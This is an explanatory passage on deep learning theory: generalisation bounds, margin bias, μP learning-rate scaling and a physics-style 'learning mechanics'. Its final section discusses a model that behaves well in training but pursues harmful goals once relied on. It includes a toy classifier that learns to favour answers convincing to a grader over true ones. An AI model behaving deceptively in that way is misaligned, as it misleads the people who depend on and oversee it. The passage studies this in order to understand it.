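Some critics think theorists have spent too much effort on generalisation bounds. They argue that many bounds are vacuous for the networks people use, and that measures of a whole class's complexity do not distinguish good solutions from bad ones within it. They want theorists to spend more time explaining how networks are observed to behave.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) makes a related complaint in *Position* about idealised theory in general: its theorems rarely lead to predictions anyone can check on a modern network. He wants researchers to start with an idea about how learning works, derive an observable sign of it and design an experiment to look for that sign. The max-margin bias is one of his examples of good practice. If this bias carries over to deep networks, the normalised margin should keep rising after the training error reaches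 zero, and Lyu and Li observed this.

That experiment tests whether the bias exists, not whether it causes good generalisation. Bounds can also have observable consequences, such as the difference in normalised margins that Bartlett and colleagues found between true and random labels.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a different goal, a "learning mechanics" modelled on physics that predicts how training usually goes. They value accurate predictions of average behaviour above worst-case guarantees. The theory should start from the equations of training, make quantitative claims that experiments can refute, and be explicit about where it stops working.

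One approach replaces a network with a linear approximation around its starting weights. For squared loss, theorists can then predict the average test error, rather than only bound it, from the structure of the inputs and the target function. But the approximation leaves out how networks learn new internal features, and it often overestimates how much data they need.

Another example is how the best learning rate depends on a network's width, which is the kind of "what if" question that Woodward's account favours. With the usual way of scaling a network, the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider. Greg Yang and colleagues derived a different scaling, known as μP, that keeps it nearly constant. Developers can then save money by tuning the learning rate on a small network and using it on a large one. Because of this result, at least one sceptic of deep learning theory has conceded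 that the field has made cumulative, tested progress. But μP does not explain why SGD generalises, and the same sceptic still thinks a theory of that is far from established.

Simon and colleagues note that researchers have described the bias towards simple functions precisely only in very specific settings, and they list the right notion of complexity as an open problem. They also want a theory of natural data, since no method can generalise on completely arbitrary data. The margin argument leaves the same gap by assuming a wide margin.

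Even if we could accurately predict a model's average behaviour, we would still need guarantees when one failure in a thousand is serious. But a guarantee is useful only if its assumptions hold where we use the model. Margin bounds assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training set.

### Helpful or deceptive behaviour

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, funds research on how training shapes behaviour. Its research agenda *Learning Theory* lists as an open problem which optimisers or architectures most strongly favour helpful over deceptive behaviour. As the agenda points out, infinitely many functions can match the training data and differ elsewhere, so a model could behave well throughout training and then pursue harmful goals once people rely on it.

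A low error bound doesn't help to tell such models apart, because both can have low error on the training distribution if the harmful behaviour appears only in situations that training never covers. A characterisation of the solution is more promising, because it could in principle identify which of the two models training converges towards.

Suppose a linear classifier decides whether to approve an answer. One feature records whether the answer is true, and another records whether it looks convincing to the person grading it. The two features always agree in training, and every example multiplied by its label is (1, 2). Gradient descent from zero then approaches the direction (1, 2), coordinate descent approaches (0, 1), and sign descent approaches (1, 1).

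A true but unconvincing answer might have features (1, −2). All three classifiers reject it, with scores of −3, −2 and −1. If the training examples had been (2, 1) instead, gradient descent would have approached (2, 1) and given a true but unconvincing answer with features (2, −1) a score of 3. Here the scale of the features decides which feature the classifier relies on, and changing the optimiser would not have corrected the original mistake.

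We can answer the question in this example because we chose the features and their scales. For a large language model, nobody knows which internal features would produce honest or deceptive behaviour, or which of these behaviours the network can implement with smaller weights. The theorems for deep networks also describe what happens as the training loss approaches zero, but a language model's loss on ordinary text stays well above zero because the next word is rarely certain. Even where the theorems apply, they usually guarantee only a KKT point, and two networks that behave very differently outside the training set could both be KKT points.
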